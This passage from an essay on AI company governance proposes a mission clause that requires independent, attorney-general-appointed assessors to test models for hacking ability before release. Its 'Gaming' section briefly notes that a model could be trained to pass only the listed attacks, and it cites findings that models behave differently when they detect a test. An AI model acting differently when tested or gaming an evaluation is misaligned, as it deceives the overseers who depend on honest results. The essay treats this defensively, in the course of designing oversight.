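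Assessors can also become too friendly with the company they assess. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, though it can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It helps that Transluce takes no payment. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an assessor that hopes for such an offer has a reason to go easy on the company.

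A charter could reduce this danger by having someone other than the company choose the assessor, pay it from a separate fund and appoint it for a fixed term. The charter should also control the timetable for publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication. That's reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, as long as the delay has a limit. Even then, good drafting can't do much about the fact that very few organisations can do this work and all of them depend on AI companies for continued access.

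### Who could object

An assessor can report a breach, but someone has to be able to act on the report. Dorff and Whitmer want an enforcer who is truly independent and has the resources and incentives to protect the public. They suggest the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts.

The Collective Intelligence Project offers several ways to involve the public:

- An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which carries the right to stop the company if it commits specified violations of its mission.
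- A rotating council of experts and members of the public could take up the most contentious questions. It could have a seat on the board or work under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does.
- Juries could give severity scores to test results when it isn't clear whether a harm is acceptable.

Of these, only the golden share clearly lets outsiders enforce anything. A council with one board seat would lose most votes, and a company can ignore a jury whose verdict doesn't bind it. But juries could help decide what rate of helping with attacks is too high for a model. Technical experts can report the rate, but they can't settle that question alone because it depends partly on what risks people are willing to bear.

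Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, are wary of participation that companies run, because the company usually picks the questions, leaves out contentious ones and decides which recommendations are feasible. They would rather strengthen people's ability to challenge decisions, which requires that outsiders can organise, get independent information and rely on a real separation of powers. Applied to AI missions, their argument suggests that if nobody can say for certain what benefits humanity, the people affected should at least be able to dispute the company's answer.

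Shareholders might also be able to hold a company to its mission. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, an AI Now Institute summary of her report on AI companies' structures, expects going public to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But going public also gives campaigners two ways to apply pressure, through shareholder activism and through the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so it works best on specific statements. For example, if a company tells investors it never releases a model without an outside test, someone could prove that claim false. But this law protects investors' money, and a reckless release might make them richer.

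The mission should specify the consequence of a violation as carefully as it specifies who enforces it. Unlike a fixed fine, stopping a release is a penalty that grows with the company's incentive to break the rule, because the company loses whatever the release was worth.

Finally, a promise is secure only if the people who dislike it can't remove it. Fortune (2026) reports a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI would need their consent, which is more protection than Anthropic's safety policy had when the company dropped its promise to pause. A charter could similarly let the company tighten a rule alone but require an outsider's consent to loosen it. It is best to add this requirement early. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that a company may be unable to change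 its structure later without upsetting powerful stakeholders.

### One clause, rewritten

OpenAI's current mission clause is short:

> to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity

The version below keeps that sentence and adds rules for one danger, hacking. The wording and numbers are invented for illustration.

> The corporation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It must follow these rules in pursuing that purpose. (1) A covered model is any model more capable at hacking than the models on a public list that the assessor maintains. If this is in doubt, the model is covered. (2) The corporation may not give anyone outside it access to a covered model until the assessor finds in writing that the model has passed the release test. (3) In the release test, skilled testers have four weeks and the same access that customers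 will have. The model passes if they can get it to complete no more than 2 of the 40 attacks on the assessor's secret list. If the result is unclear, the model fails. (4) The attorney general chooses the assessor for a five-year term. The corporation pays into a fund that the attorney general controls, and may not dismiss the assessor. (5) Within 30 days of deciding to release or withhold a covered model, the board publishes the assessor's finding and its own reasons. It may leave out only details that would help an attacker. (6) The attorney general or the Safety and Security Committee may ask a court to halt a release that breaches rule 2, without having to show that it has harmed anyone. (7) The assessor may replace attacks on the list with harder ones. Any other change to these rules needs the attorney general's consent.

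This is long for a mission clause, but it is much shorter than the contracts these companies sign for computer chips.

Suppose the company finishes a model that is very good at hacking. Testers get it to complete 9 of the 40 attacks. Engineers have a new filter that they believe would block most of them, but a retest would take four weeks, and a rival plans to launch a similar model in three. The board has six options.

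| Option | Under the broad sentence | Under the redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release the model today as it is | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Add the filter and release today without a retest | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Give it today to 50 security firms only | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Add the filter, retest, and release if it passes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use it only inside the company | Allowed | Allowed |
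| Shelve it | Allowed | Allowed, with published reasons |

The broad sentence rules out nothing, because the directors can present any of the six options as good for humanity.

Under the redraft, the judge has much less to decide. If the company released the model today, the attorney general would ask whether the assessor had found in writing that the model passed. The assessor has made no such finding, so the release would be a breach, whatever the directors believed about humanity. The company could still argue that the rule didn't cover the model, but the rule resolves doubts against the company.

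### What the redraft gets wrong

Banning access for the 50 security firms might be a mistake, because they could use the model to find flaws in their customers' software before criminals do. A drafter could add an exception for them, but then the company would have a reason to label more and more of its customers as security firms. Capping the exception at a fixed number of firms, each approved by the assessor, would limit this abuse.

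The redraft also allows the company to keep using the model internally, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI left a similar gap in its Frontier Governance Framework. To close the gap, a drafter could require a separate test before the company lets a covered model work as an agent on computers connected to the internet. This would slow research, and the company would object to it more strongly than to a delayed launch.

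The retest lets the rival launch at least a week earlier. One objection to strict terms is that they put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage, and O'Keefe and colleagues took it seriously enough to make competitiveness one of the requirements for their own clause. The company could bear a week's delay, but if the model kept failing for six months, it could lose customers, staff and investors, and the world would get the rival's untested model anyway.

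A law could avoid this problem by applying the same rule to every company, and at least one company has asked for something similar. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Until such a law exists, a company can limit what it gives up by covering only a few severe dangers. The objection is much weaker against a rule that delays one dangerous model than against a promise to stop all development.

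Gaming is a harder problem. The company could train its model to refuse the 40 attacks while leaving it able to carry out a forty-first. Keeping the list secret and replacing attacks regularly would make that more difficult. But the model itself may behave differently when it detects a test, an effect Apollo Research has found in models.

Scoring takes judgment as well. METR reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to complete software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain behaviour. So "2 of 40" is less exact than it looks. The assessor would decide what counts as completing an attack, as company staff do now, but unlike them would gain nothing from a launch.

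Tests also go out of date. A list of attacks fixed in a certificate of incorporation would age quickly, so the redraft puts the procedure in the certificate and leaves the list to the assessor. The limit of two attacks could also become wrong, because by 2030 any two attacks on the list might be catastrophic, or defences might be so good that ten would be harmless. The attorney general could agree to change the limit, but a busy office might be slow to do so.

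### Keeping the broad purpose

No list of dangers is complete. A model could pass the hacking test and still be extraordinarily good at manipulating voters. If the company's mission covered only hacking, its directors could release the model without violating the mission, and stockholders might question a decision to withhold it.

There is good reason to keep the broad purpose and pair it with precise procedures. The broad purpose lets directors hold back a model for a reason the drafters didn't foresee, and the procedures stop them from releasing one that has failed its test. This is compatible with Cohen and Suzor's view that the meaning of the public interest should stay open to revision, because a fixed procedure doesn't require a fixed idea of what is good for humanity.

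But combining a broad purpose with specific rules can fail if the text doesn't say which prevails, which was a weakness of Ben & Jerry's mission. An AI company's directors could argue that releasing a model that failed the test serves humanity, and that this purpose overrides the test. To prevent this, the redraft should say that the broad purpose may give directors a reason to do more than the rules require, but never excuses breaking them. It should also say that passing the test doesn't by itself justify a release, because otherwise the company will soon aim only to pass.

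Even then, the broad half of the mission would be about as hard to enforce as it is today. If directors released the manipulative model, nobody could point to a rule they had broken. A drafter could address part of this by letting the assessor declare that a model poses a serious danger outside the existing tests. The declaration would suspend the model's release for 60 days while the board responded in writing and the Safety and Security Committee decided what to do. This would give the assessor some of the discretion that the redraft takes away from the board, but the time limit and the committee's decision would keep that power fairly small. A company racing a rival would still resent the delay.
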